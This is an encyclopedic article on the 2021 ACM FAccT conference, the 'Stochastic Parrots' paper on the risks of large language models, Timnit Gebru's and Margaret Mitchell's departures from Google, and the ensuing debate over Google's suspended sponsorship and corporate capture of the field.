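# ACM FAccT 2021: the conference, the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the break with Google

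## The conference, its new name and its March 2021 programme

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting about the social effects of computer systems, especially those that score people or make decisions about them. It is affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest scientific society in computing. The fourth meeting took place online from 3 to 10 March 2021. Researchers presented 82 papers. One of them, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", was already well known because a dispute over it had ended three months earlier with co-author Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

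The field studies problems like the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both of these senses. Mathematics alone cannot settle which kind of fairness to choose, so this computing conference also seeks contributions from lawyers, philosophers and sociologists.

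*Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) counts FAccT among the "AI ethics" conferences. AI ethics here means research and advocacy centred on the harms of existing systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. AI safety means research and advocacy centred on keeping increasingly capable AI under control, including the risk of catastrophe. Only a small part of the 2021 programme dealt with large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words and can therefore produce text.

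### From FAT* to FAccT

According to the announcement of the first conference (FAT*, 2018), the series grew out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, then more than four years old, and smaller workshops on recommender systems and language processing. The first conference, at New York University's law school in February 2018, had 17 peer-reviewed papers, and the organisers expected over 450 people. The two best-paper awards went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a program loses when its designers require it to be fair, and a case study of a risk score on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

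The conference met in Atlanta in 2019, the year it affiliated with the ACM, and in Barcelona in January 2020. Shin (2020), a data scientist who had attended every year, wrote in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* that the Barcelona meeting added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and a set of sessions called CRAFT, for "Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency". CRAFT brought in activists, lawyers, policymakers and others from outside academia, partly to criticise the field.

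The conference was previously called FAT*. The organisers said in Atlanta that they would change the name, and repeated this in the call for papers for Barcelona. Sources differ slightly on when the change took place. ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2023) give 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened, while ACM FAccT's answers to common questions place it after that meeting. Either way, the 2021 conference was the first to carry the new name. The organisers said they wanted "to support greater inclusion" but did not elaborate, though the old initials spell a common insult. They chose FAccT after a year of consulting the community and vetting candidates.

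### A week online

The organisers had planned to hold the fourth meeting in Toronto but moved it online because of the pandemic. ACM FAccT warned on its registration page that this would not make it free, since the platform, streaming, software licences and technical staff cost money. Fees depended on ability to pay. For the whole week, ACM members who booked early paid $25 if they were students or worked for a non-profit, $75 if they worked in a university or government, and $300 if they came from industry. People in countries that the ACM classes as economically developing got a further deep discount, and anyone who was out of work or short of money could ask for the student rate.

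The conference also offered bandwidth grants, which covered the extra cost of an adequate internet connection, and carers' grants, which covered the cost of looking after dependants during the sessions. Recipients had to pay these costs first and were reimbursed against receipts.

Speakers recorded their talks in advance. Each paper session typically had an hour for watching the recordings together and 45 minutes for live questions. For the first time, two sessions ran side by side. The organisers captioned every recording and hired human captioners for the panels and keynote discussions. To give most time zones at least some of the programme during working hours, they ran the first two days of papers from 11:45 UTC until 01:30 the next morning. Shin (2021), in *Tutorials at FAccT 2021*, found the hours "a bit brutal" from six hours behind UTC, with a start at six in the morning, but liked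 having the video, messages and discussion boards in one place.

More than 600 people attended the conference in 2020. In a press release before the 2021 opening, Richard Zemel, one of the general chairs, said he expected attendance to double (ACM FAccT, 2021).

### How the chairs chose the papers

The programme chairs of ACM FAccT (2021) reported in their welcome to the conference that they accepted 82 of 328 submissions, or one in four.

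| Year | Submissions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 162 | |
| 2020 | 290 | +79% |
| 2021 | 328 | +13% |

The call for papers listed ten areas, from algorithm development and privacy to law, education and "humanistic theory and critique". ACM FAccT said it especially welcomed work on racism and anti-Blackness in computing, and on kinds of marginalisation that the field had neglected.

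Authors submitted anonymised papers by 7 October 2020, and the reviewers were anonymous too. Reviewers bid for the papers they felt able to judge, and at least three of the programme committee's 232 members read each paper. Authors could send a rebuttal if they found extraordinary errors or problems of equity in the reviews. Area chairs, senior researchers who each oversaw one subject, then led a discussion among the reviewers, especially where scores diverged, and proposed a slate of papers. At a final online meeting, the programme chairs and general chairs reviewed every proposed decision and discussed the borderline cases. This seems to conflict with the conference's general rules, which say that general chairs take no part in decisions on individual papers. Authors heard the result on 11 December.

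The general chairs, who ran the whole conference, were Zemel, a co-founder of the Vector Institute in Toronto, Madeleine Clare Elish of Google Research and William Isaac of DeepMind. The programme chairs, who ran the scientific side, were Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego, Sampath Kannan of the University of Pennsylvania, David Robinson of Cornell, and Margaret Mitchell, whom the call for papers listed under Google Research. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, Alphabet, so three of these seven chairs came from one corporate group. The review rules address the most direct conflict of interest by barring chairs and reviewers from decisions on papers by anyone with the same employer.

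Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, served as area chairs. The programme chairs referred to the trouble at Google in their welcome without naming the company. They wrote that some colleagues had fought for "a technology industry where they could do meaningful AI ethics work".

### Students, tutorials and CRAFT

The week opened with a doctoral colloquium. Its chairs accepted 84 of 96 applicants, recruited 23 mentors, and grouped the students by theme so they would meet people from other disciplines.

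Tutorials took up all of 4 March. The chairs picked 13 from more than 37 proposals and invited another four. Elias Bareinboim began one of them by explaining that the plaintiff in a discrimination suit has to show that unfair treatment caused the harm, which a statistical gap between two groups cannot show by itself. He therefore used structural causal models, which combine diagrams and equations to set out which factors influence which others. With these he separated the direct effect of, say, a person's race on a decision from indirect effects and from coincidence. The session led Shin to caution that when analysts ask what would have happened to the same person in another group, they tend to hold the rest of the diagram fixed, although nothing guarantees that it would stay fixed.

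In another tutorial, Chirag Agarwal described weaknesses in methods meant to explain why a program reached its decision. Some give a different explanation when only the random number that starts the calculation changes. A bank using such a method could therefore give a customer a reason for refusing a loan that depends on that random number. Shin thought the 90-minute slots were too short for more than an overview.

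CRAFT followed a day later, with ten sessions chosen from over 24 proposals. Participants discussed contact-tracing apps, disability discrimination, disaster planning in poorer countries, and whether collecting data on race and gender helps or harms the people concerned. ACM FAccT left parts of these sessions unrecorded and released no recordings of the rest, so that people could talk freely. The organisers promised written reports instead.

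### Keynotes and panels

Each of the three main days, 8 to 10 March, had an hour-long panel followed by an hour-long keynote. The organisers introduced the panels that year for disciplines and regions that earlier programmes had neglected. Alix Dunn of the consultancy Computer Says Maybe moderated all three.

Monday's subject was health. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Seda Gürses and Inioluwa Deborah Raji discussed machine learning and unequal health during the pandemic, and Yeshimabeit Milner then gave the keynote "Health, Technology, and Race". Milner runs Data for Black Lives, an American organisation that uses data in political organising. According to Shin (2021), in *FAccT 2021. AI audit, governance, and trustworthiness*, Milner opened by telling the audience that it would never achieve fairness, accountability and transparency without first demanding justice, power and self-determination. The main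 example was a COVID-19 dataset that members of Data for Black Lives had put together themselves, both to document how much worse the disease had hit Black people and to build Black communities' political power. Milner argued that an intervention which leaves the people concerned with no more power than before is liable to hurt them, even if it is well meant. Milner ended by asking researchers to stop, reflect and work out what they need to unlearn.

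Shin noted that critics had long found many of the conference's papers too abstract and too far removed from the people the systems affect. Shin took the choice of Milner as a sign that the organisers had listened.

On Tuesday Kosuke Imai, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Ricardo Silva discussed the limits of causal reasoning about fairness. Katrina Ligett then gave her keynote, "In Praise of (Flawed) Mathematical Models", and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University of Utah responded. Ligett, who works on data privacy and algorithmic fairness at the Hebrew University, was the only one of the three keynote speakers from a computer science department.

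Wednesday's panel, "The Future is Up for Grabs", included Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, Cori Crider of the legal group Foxglove and Vidushi Marda of the free-expression organisation Article 19. Julia Angwin, who had led the COMPAS investigation at ProPublica, gave the last keynote. By 2021 she was editor-in-chief of The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, and she spoke largely about method. As Shin (2021) recounted in *FAccT 2021. Journalism, data leverage, education, and language models*, engineers and journalists at The Markup work on stories together and send their draft findings to outside experts for criticism before publication. They then publish an article for the general reader and a long account of the method, usually with the data and code so that others can repeat the analysis.

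Angwin's examples showed how to study a program whose owner will not reveal how it works. In some projects the reporters collected search results. In others they created many accounts and compared how a site treated them, or asked volunteers to install an app that copied what Facebook showed them. In the discussion Angwin said that all data is political because somebody decided to collect it. The United States has no national database of police violence, and Angwin took that gap as evidence of what the government wants to know. Asked how technology workers could help, Angwin suggested giving money to local news organisations.

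### Papers and awards

Several researchers did the same sort of outside checking. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Guha and colleagues (2021) tested the phone-location data that health authorities used during the pandemic to see where people were going. Nobody knows the age or race of the people such data misses, so the team turned to North Carolina's voter rolls, which record who voted in 2018 and where, along with each voter's age and race. They compared the known turnout at polling places with the visits in the phone data and found that older and non-white voters were less likely to appear. An authority that used the phone data to allocate resources could therefore send too little to the people at highest risk from the virus.

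Abhisek Dash and colleagues audited Amazon, which sells its own brands alongside its competitors'. They mapped how its recommendations led from one product to another, and found that sponsored recommendations gave Amazon's own brands greater exposure.

"Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability", by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, addressed the problem that an audit achieves little unless somebody has to act on it. An impact assessment is a study of how a system will affect people, modelled on the environmental report prepared before a road is built. The paper compared such assessments across several fields and concluded that poor ones neither reduce harm nor improve how institutions govern their systems. A useful assessment has to connect the institution with the people its system affects and make it answerable for the result. Bran Knowles and John Richards compared public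 trust in AI to trust in airlines. Passengers board without seeing the maintenance log because they trust regulators to check the airline and punish lapses. Knowles and Richards expected public trust in AI to form in the same way, and thought that publishing more documentation would do little for that trust unless outsiders with authority could examine the documents.

Other contributors criticised the field's own practices. Raji and two co-authors surveyed more than 250 AI ethics courses at over 100 universities and found that computer science departments commonly taught the subject without involving the disciplines that had studied it longest. The programme also covered regions outside North America and Europe, with "Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa" and "Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond".

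A best-paper award went to *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021), one of the more mathematical contributions. The paper models a society with a limited number of opportunities, such as university places, to allocate in each generation. A place benefits the person who gets it and may also raise their family's social position, so that the next generation can make more of its opportunities. The best allocation has to trade off these two benefits, and a rule based only on the present generation omits the second. Carnegie Mellon University lists the award among Hoda Heidari's honours, and a 2022 extended abstract of the paper appeared in a series reserved for the best papers of other conferences.

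Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied how censorship affects language technology. One of their sources was Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia that developers often use to train language programs. They examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. In embeddings from the censored text, "democracy" was close to negative words, while "surveillance", "social control" and the name of the Communist Party were close to positive ones. Programs that rated news headlines as positive or negative showed a similar bias, which came from the censored text and not from any instruction to favour the government.

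The recordings of this paper and "Stochastic Parrots", which also concerns what language models absorb from their training text, shared a slot on the last evening. The conference ended at midnight UTC with a 45-minute town hall. The Executive Committee, the small body that runs the series from year to year, is responsible for this event.

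## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru asked Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethical problems of large language models. Bender had not, so the two decided to write a paper together. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell then jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. According to Simonite's (2021) *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from the team. The paper surveys other people's research, and Mitchell expected it to come across as boring.

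Google had a substantial commercial interest in language models. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind the new models, in 2017, and its model BERT helped power its search engine. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, added that BERT runs best on processors available only to Google's cloud customers, so the company gains when other firms adopt it.

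### Energy, money and who pays

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) starts with how fast language models had grown. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
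| T-NLG (Microsoft) | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C (Google) | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C the number of parameters rose about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold.

The emissions figures came from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and two co-authors. They estimated that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The procedure included a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a model and keeps the best. A single training run of BERT, without such a search, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. The team also estimated that using this kind of search to gain 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing.

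In April 2021, a month after the conference, David Patterson and colleagues, including Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. It corrected the 284-tonne estimate from Strubell's team to about 3 tonnes, one eighty-eighth of the original figure. Google had run the search in question and knew the details. Strubell's team had assumed full-sized models and average equipment, whereas Google had tested the designs on a small stand-in task in an efficient data centre.

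That removes the largest number from the argument, though much of the argument did not depend on it. Bender and colleagues had noted that running a widely used model may in the long run take far more energy than training it, and their main concern was who would be harmed. Climate change reaches marginalised people first, while most language technology serves people who can afford a smart speaker and who speak a language variety it can handle. Bender's team asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The financial cost also limits the research to rich organisations.

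### Web text and documentation debt

Bender and colleagues described how even a very large collection of web text leaves people out at several stages. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the big sites, and one researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them. Some older people prefer to write about age discrimination on their own blogs, but fewer pages link to those, so a program that follows links is less likely to find them.

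Developers then filter the text they have collected. To build a training set that Google used for Switch-C, engineers removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay people use words such as "twink" among themselves, including text that describes gay people positively.

Language use also changes after a model is trained. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings more fully and returned to older cases. A model trained on the earlier text would keep the earlier framing, a problem "Stochastic Parrots" calls "value-lock". Retraining often enough to keep up would probably be too expensive even for large companies.

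Testing a finished model for bias catches only some of these problems. Automatic toxicity-scoring tools tend to rate sentences as more toxic when they merely mention marginalised groups. A tester also has to know beforehand which groups to look at, and researchers have generally started from the categories in American law.

For these reasons, Bender and colleagues emphasized the data most. They warned of "documentation debt", in which a team's datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Nobody can then find out what the data contains, correct it or be held accountable for it. They proposed that projects budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers. Gebru had worked on this problem before, in a proposal that every dataset come with a datasheet like those electronics firms supply with components.

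### Research effort

"Stochastic Parrots" also criticized how researchers used their time, an argument that is less often repeated. About 26% of papers sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of this work sought higher scores on tests of language understanding, though earlier experiments had shown that models could pass some of these tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. Bender and colleagues held that a model trained only on text has no access to meaning, so they doubted that such scores brought the field closer to its goal. They thought the time could have gone into smaller, carefully chosen datasets, or into languages with almost no technology. This part of their argument has held up worst, because larger models kept becoming more useful for years afterwards.

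"Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends steps to take before building anything. It says researchers should first weigh the environmental and financial cost, and report the energy they use. They should hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They should also identify everyone the system will affect, including people who never use it, and find out what those people value. The paper acknowledges that large models can help marginalised groups, for instance through better automatic captions for Deaf people. It suggests looking for other ways to provide the same benefit. If only large models would do, it suggests limiting the harm by watermarking synthetic text so that readers could detect it, and perhaps by regulation.

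### Goldberg's criticism

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the content but objected to the framing. He argued that none of the concerns was about size, since a small model can also be wasteful, learn from bad data and produce racist text. He thought the framing might lead readers to wrongly conclude that small models are safe. He also pointed out that Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's own list, was computationally more efficient than some smaller ones. Gebru replied on social media that the authors had counted training data size as part of model size. Goldberg answered that they had shown only that a large dataset does not guarantee diversity, not that a large dataset is bad.

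He was right that the number of parameters is a poor guide to energy use, but "not a single criticism" is an overstatement. The paper cites research in which larger models leaked personal information from their training text more readily than smaller ones. Documentation debt also depends directly on dataset size. It answers the question in the title, since a dataset is too big when its makers lack the resources to document it.

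Goldberg's other objection was political. He thought "Stochastic Parrots" prescribed models that reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, and he considered it at least as defensible to model language as people use it. For example, a program trained on text without slurs cannot recognise and flag them. Readers who replied under his text thought he had mistaken a list of possible harms for a set of rules, and he granted that their reading was possible. It fits the paper better, since "Stochastic Parrots" criticises the practice of deleting pages that contain forbidden words.

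### From submission to departure

Papers were due on 7 October 2020. Google reviews its employees' papers before they submit them, and it approved "Stochastic Parrots". Many people there knew about the paper. When Gebru mentioned the draft to Dean that autumn, he replied that it was not his area but he would learn from reading it.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that on 19 November, six weeks after the deadline, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, instructed her in a meeting to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru had until 27 November. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it, which he did on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November. As Simonite reported from Gebru's recollection and notes, its writers complained that the authors treated some topics "casually" and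 painted too bleak a picture, and they claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the dangers described. They suggested no specific changes. The next day Gebru sent a six-page answer asking how to revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia replied, asking only for confirmation that Gebru had withdrawn it or removed the names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope.

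The second email went to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. Platformer, a technology newsletter, published it in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that women had made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year and that no manager had any incentive to do better. She described the order to retract her paper as silencing a marginalised voice, and advised readers to work on holding leaders accountable and seeking outside pressure, such as from Congress.

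The next evening, while travelling, Gebru learned from a member of her team that she had supposedly resigned. Google had already cut off her work account, and she found Kacholia's answer in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to the conditions, and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

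### The two accounts compared

In an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer printed below Gebru's, Dean said that Gebru had set conditions and had written that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date", and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her. VentureBeat reported her as saying that she had never offered to resign, but this is hard to reconcile with her own account, reported by DatacenterDynamics, that her first email said she would resign after an appropriate time if Google would not discuss the paper. So she had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date still to be settled. Google then ended her job immediately and cited her conduct as the reason, which Dean's email leaves out. An employer that ends someone's job at once over their conduct has dismissed them, even if they were ready to leave later.

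Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Gebru did not dispute the one-day notice in her email, but wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing. Dean also acknowledged that somebody approved the submission. In an open letter reported by The Swaddle, Gebru's former colleagues wrote that Google gave its approval in October and withdrew it in November without written feedback. The authors may well have been late, but the company approved the paper anyway, and lateness does not explain why it ordered them to retract the paper six weeks later.

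Dean's objection to the content was that the authors ignored research showing much greater efficiency in large models, and recent work on reducing bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* checked this against an early draft. The draft had 128 references and mentioned work on making models smaller and cheaper and on measuring their bias, though the authors argued that such work was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Patterson's recalculation showed that Dean had a point about emissions, but it was done only later. Authors normally fill gaps that a reviewer finds in their references, and Gebru was asking to do that. She had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment and was working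 on a plan for revisions.

Whether this was censorship depends partly on how the word is defined. Google did not stop publication, since the outside authors could go ahead without it, but it forbade its own researchers to put their names on the paper and would not show them its reasons in writing. According to Simonite, Google said its managers were guarded because they feared that Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. Who decided against the paper, and why, remains unclear. Some employees suspected commercial motives, and one person familiar with the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams working on responsible AI. Kahn's comparison with OpenAI complicates the commercial explanation, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 yet discussed many of the same problems in its own paper on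 the model.

Dean also told staff that Gebru had urged them to stop work on diversity programmes. She had dismissed those programmes as useless, but she advised staff to put pressure on the leadership instead of continuing with the documents and discussions.

### The petition and Mitchell's dismissal

An open letter supporting Gebru called her treatment "unprecedented research censorship". More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed it by 4 December, when MIT Technology Review reported on the draft paper. Kahn counted over 5,300 signatures by 9 December, more than 2,200 of them from Google employees. By 15 December over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised on 9 December to look into the matter. A week later Fortune (2020) carried a report that Google AI researchers had written to management asking it, among other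 requests, to take Gebru back and to remove Kacholia from their chain of command.

Meanwhile, according to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to gather evidence from her work email, pulling out notes in which she had recorded incidents of alleged discrimination. On 20 January 2021 Google said that this had triggered a security system and that it had suspended her. It dismissed her on 19 February, citing breaches of its code of conduct and the removal of confidential business documents. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two accounts don't contradict each other on the facts, but they differ over whether the breach was Google's real reason for firing her or a pretext.

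By then Google had finished its review of Gebru's departure. NDTV reported that Dean apologised for how he had handled it, and the company said it would grade executives on workforce diversity. It did not reinstate either woman. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google.

### Authors, reviewers and the talk

The published paper lists four authors: Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Shmitchell is a thinly disguised Margaret Mitchell, and her affiliation recalls the title of Gebru's six-page answer, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". According to a note at the end, seven people wrote the paper, and their employer required some of them to remove their names. Bender named all seven in the slides of a later talk. The other three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are among those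 thanked for their comments in the acknowledgements.

The paper must have been accepted before March 2021, the date sometimes given, because authors were due to receive decisions on 11 December and Goldberg was commenting on the final version by 23 January. The conference had therefore not yet announced a decision when Google ended Gebru's employment. Review was supposed to be anonymous, but the press published the title and the names of Gebru and Bender a week before the results were due.

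Three of the seven authors also held posts at the conference. The rule on shared employers excluded Mitchell, a programme chair, from the decision on this paper, so the decision would have fallen to the other three programme chairs. The authors thanked William Isaac, one of the general chairs, in the acknowledgements.

The paper's session was on 10 March, three weeks after Mitchell's dismissal. Bender repeated the talk that September with some newer references, and the slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), follow the paper closely. They begin and end with the same questions, including whether ever larger models are inevitable and whether researchers or the public need them. Shin, who followed the sessions on 10 March, took away much the same advice to step back, consider other approaches and ask whether a large model is necessary.

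## Google's suspended sponsorship and the argument over corporate money

Google was a sponsor of FAccT 2021, where "Stochastic Parrots" appeared, until a few days before the conference opened. The organisers wrote in that year's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* that outside money kept the conference affordable but raised serious concerns about its independence and about the legitimacy the conference might give its sponsors. They therefore published what sponsors received at each level.

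| Contribution | Logo on the website | Attendees' contact details | Free registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | large | yes | 8 |
| $30,000 | medium | yes | 3 |
| $20,000 | medium | no | 2 |
| $10,000 | small | no | 1 |
| $5,000 | small | no | none |

The organisers also thanked every sponsor in the opening and closing remarks. Sponsors got contact details only for attendees who had agreed to share them, and were not supposed to use them to invite a select few to parties. Eight registrations would have cost $2,400 at the early rate for ACM members from industry, so a company that gave $75,000 was mainly paying for visibility and access to possible recruits, or supporting the field.

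Sponsors had no say over papers, tutorials, invited speakers, best-paper awards or the membership of the programme committees. All contributions went into one general fund, so no sponsor could choose which sessions its money supported. These rules guarded against direct interference but did not cover sponsors' employees who helped to run the conference. One of the two sponsorship co-chairs, Bendert Zevenbergen, worked at Google. The other, Michael Ekstrand, taught computer science at Boise State University.

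### The suspension

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the programme committee, reported the suspension on Twitter on 26 February, a week after Google dismissed Mitchell. Ekstrand confirmed it to VentureBeat on 2 March, the day before the conference opened. The Executive Committee had decided that Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the conference's Strategic Plan, which aims, among other things, to keep the conference independent and "not beholden to anyone". In the statements quoted in the press, Ekstrand did not say which aim was at stake or mention Gebru or Mitchell. The timing suggests that the dismissal of Mitchell, a programme chair, was the deciding factor, since Google had remained a sponsor for almost three months after Gebru left.

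Google lost some publicity and a few perks in the suspension, but its staff kept their places on the programme and among the organisers. Ekstrand told Inside Higher Ed that Google's researchers were still welcome to attend and present their work, but would not say whether Google had got its money back. He described the decision to Times Higher Education as a pause while the organisers revised their sponsorship policy, after which Google would be "on equal footing with any other organisation". Google's sister company DeepMind remained a sponsor.

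The general chairs of ACM FAccT thanked ten remaining supporters in their welcome, six of them companies (DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Twitter) and four philanthropic organisations (the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations and Luminate). *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) also lists the Vector Institute.

### Calls to refuse Google's money

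On 8 March an employee group called Google Walkout for Change asked other conferences to follow FAccT and decline sponsorship from organisations that retaliate against researchers, according to Inside Higher Ed. The group also wanted authors' employers to submit their rules for approving publications along with each paper, and reviewers to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited. Reuters had just reported that a co-author of another Google paper had complained of "deeply insidious" edits by the legal team.

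The group asked universities to stop taking Google's money until the company committed to externally enforced standards of research integrity. That would have been costly for many universities. VentureBeat cited a 2020 analysis that found nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from large technology companies.

Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three organisations that support under-represented groups in AI, announced on 10 May that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. They cited the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and the recruiter April Christina Curley, and backed the Walkout group's demands. They went further than FAccT, which had promised only to review its own policy, by making any renewal depend on changes at Google. They also invited Google's leaders to a meeting.

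Researchers had used this kind of pressure before. As Young and colleagues recount, academics in Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from a privacy conference in 2018 because Palantir, which ran a database for the US immigration authorities, was a sponsor. They then started the Funding Matters campaign, which asked computing conferences to draw up criteria for accepting sponsors.

### The corporate-capture argument

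FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship over the company's treatment of two employees, which left open whether corporate money does harm even when the company behaves well. Young and colleagues, including P. M. Krafft, who had co-chaired FAccT's doctoral colloquium in 2021, argued that it does. They accused the conference of corporate capture, meaning that industry money and staff shape which questions a research community asks and which answers it publishes.

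They drew an analogy with medical research. For decades tobacco companies paid for research into other causes of cancer, such as heredity, and their lawyers then cited it as independent evidence that the link between smoking and disease was uncertain. Reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product. This can happen even when the methods are rigorous, because a company can also influence which results are published and how researchers interpret them. Companies can capture research in this way without anyone falsifying data or giving an order.

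Young and colleagues thought that companies acquired a reputation for ethics at FAccT while researchers concentrated on data and models and neglected the people whom the systems had hurt. They described a reception that Facebook gave in Barcelona in 2020, in a restaurant resembling a wine cave. The same week, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair of self-published magazines, where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had tables. Young and colleagues called the fair FAccT's most successful event for activists so far, but said it made Google look radical. It is hard to say what evidence would count against corporate capture if both a corporate party and an activist fair count as signs of it.

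### The Pymetrics audit

Their main case is "Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms", a paper by Christo Wilson and seven co-authors that appeared at the 2021 conference. It examined software that Pymetrics sells to employers for screening job applicants. An employer picks workers it considers successful, Pymetrics trains a model on how they perform in a set of tests, and the model scores applicants by how closely they resemble those workers.

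Pymetrics adjusts its models to meet the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring guidelines. Under the rule, a selection procedure has an adverse impact if it selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if half of the male applicants pass, at least 40% of the women should pass. Wilson's team at Northeastern University had access to the source code and reported that the software met the standard.

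Pymetrics had funded the team and set the scope of the audit. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, who was listed last, where computer scientists often put the senior author. Wilson was also on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers probably knew little of this, because the authors were anonymous to them and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at that stage. FAccT presented anonymous review as a way to protect its independence, but in this case it probably helped to hide a conflict of interest.

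Young and colleagues also objected that the audit adopted the company's definition of fairness. It did not examine whether the four-fifths rule was good enough, or who benefits from such software. An employer can use a passed test as a defence when a rejected applicant sues.

Wilson and his co-authors had disclosed the funding, the contract and the limits on their work in the published paper. They said that they had conducted the audit with complete independence, and that Pymetrics had contributed to the background, design and discussion but "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results". They called their method a "cooperative audit", meant for companies willing to let outsiders in. It let them read code that companies normally guard as a trade secret and that few would share without conditions, whereas the researchers who audited Amazon's recommendations for the same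 conference had to work from what the site displayed.

Young and colleagues did not show that the result was wrong, and they granted that an independent team might have reached it too. They doubted, though, that the paper would have been submitted if the software had failed. The record of drug trials makes this suspicion reasonable, but whether it holds here depends on what the contract said about publication, which they did not examine.

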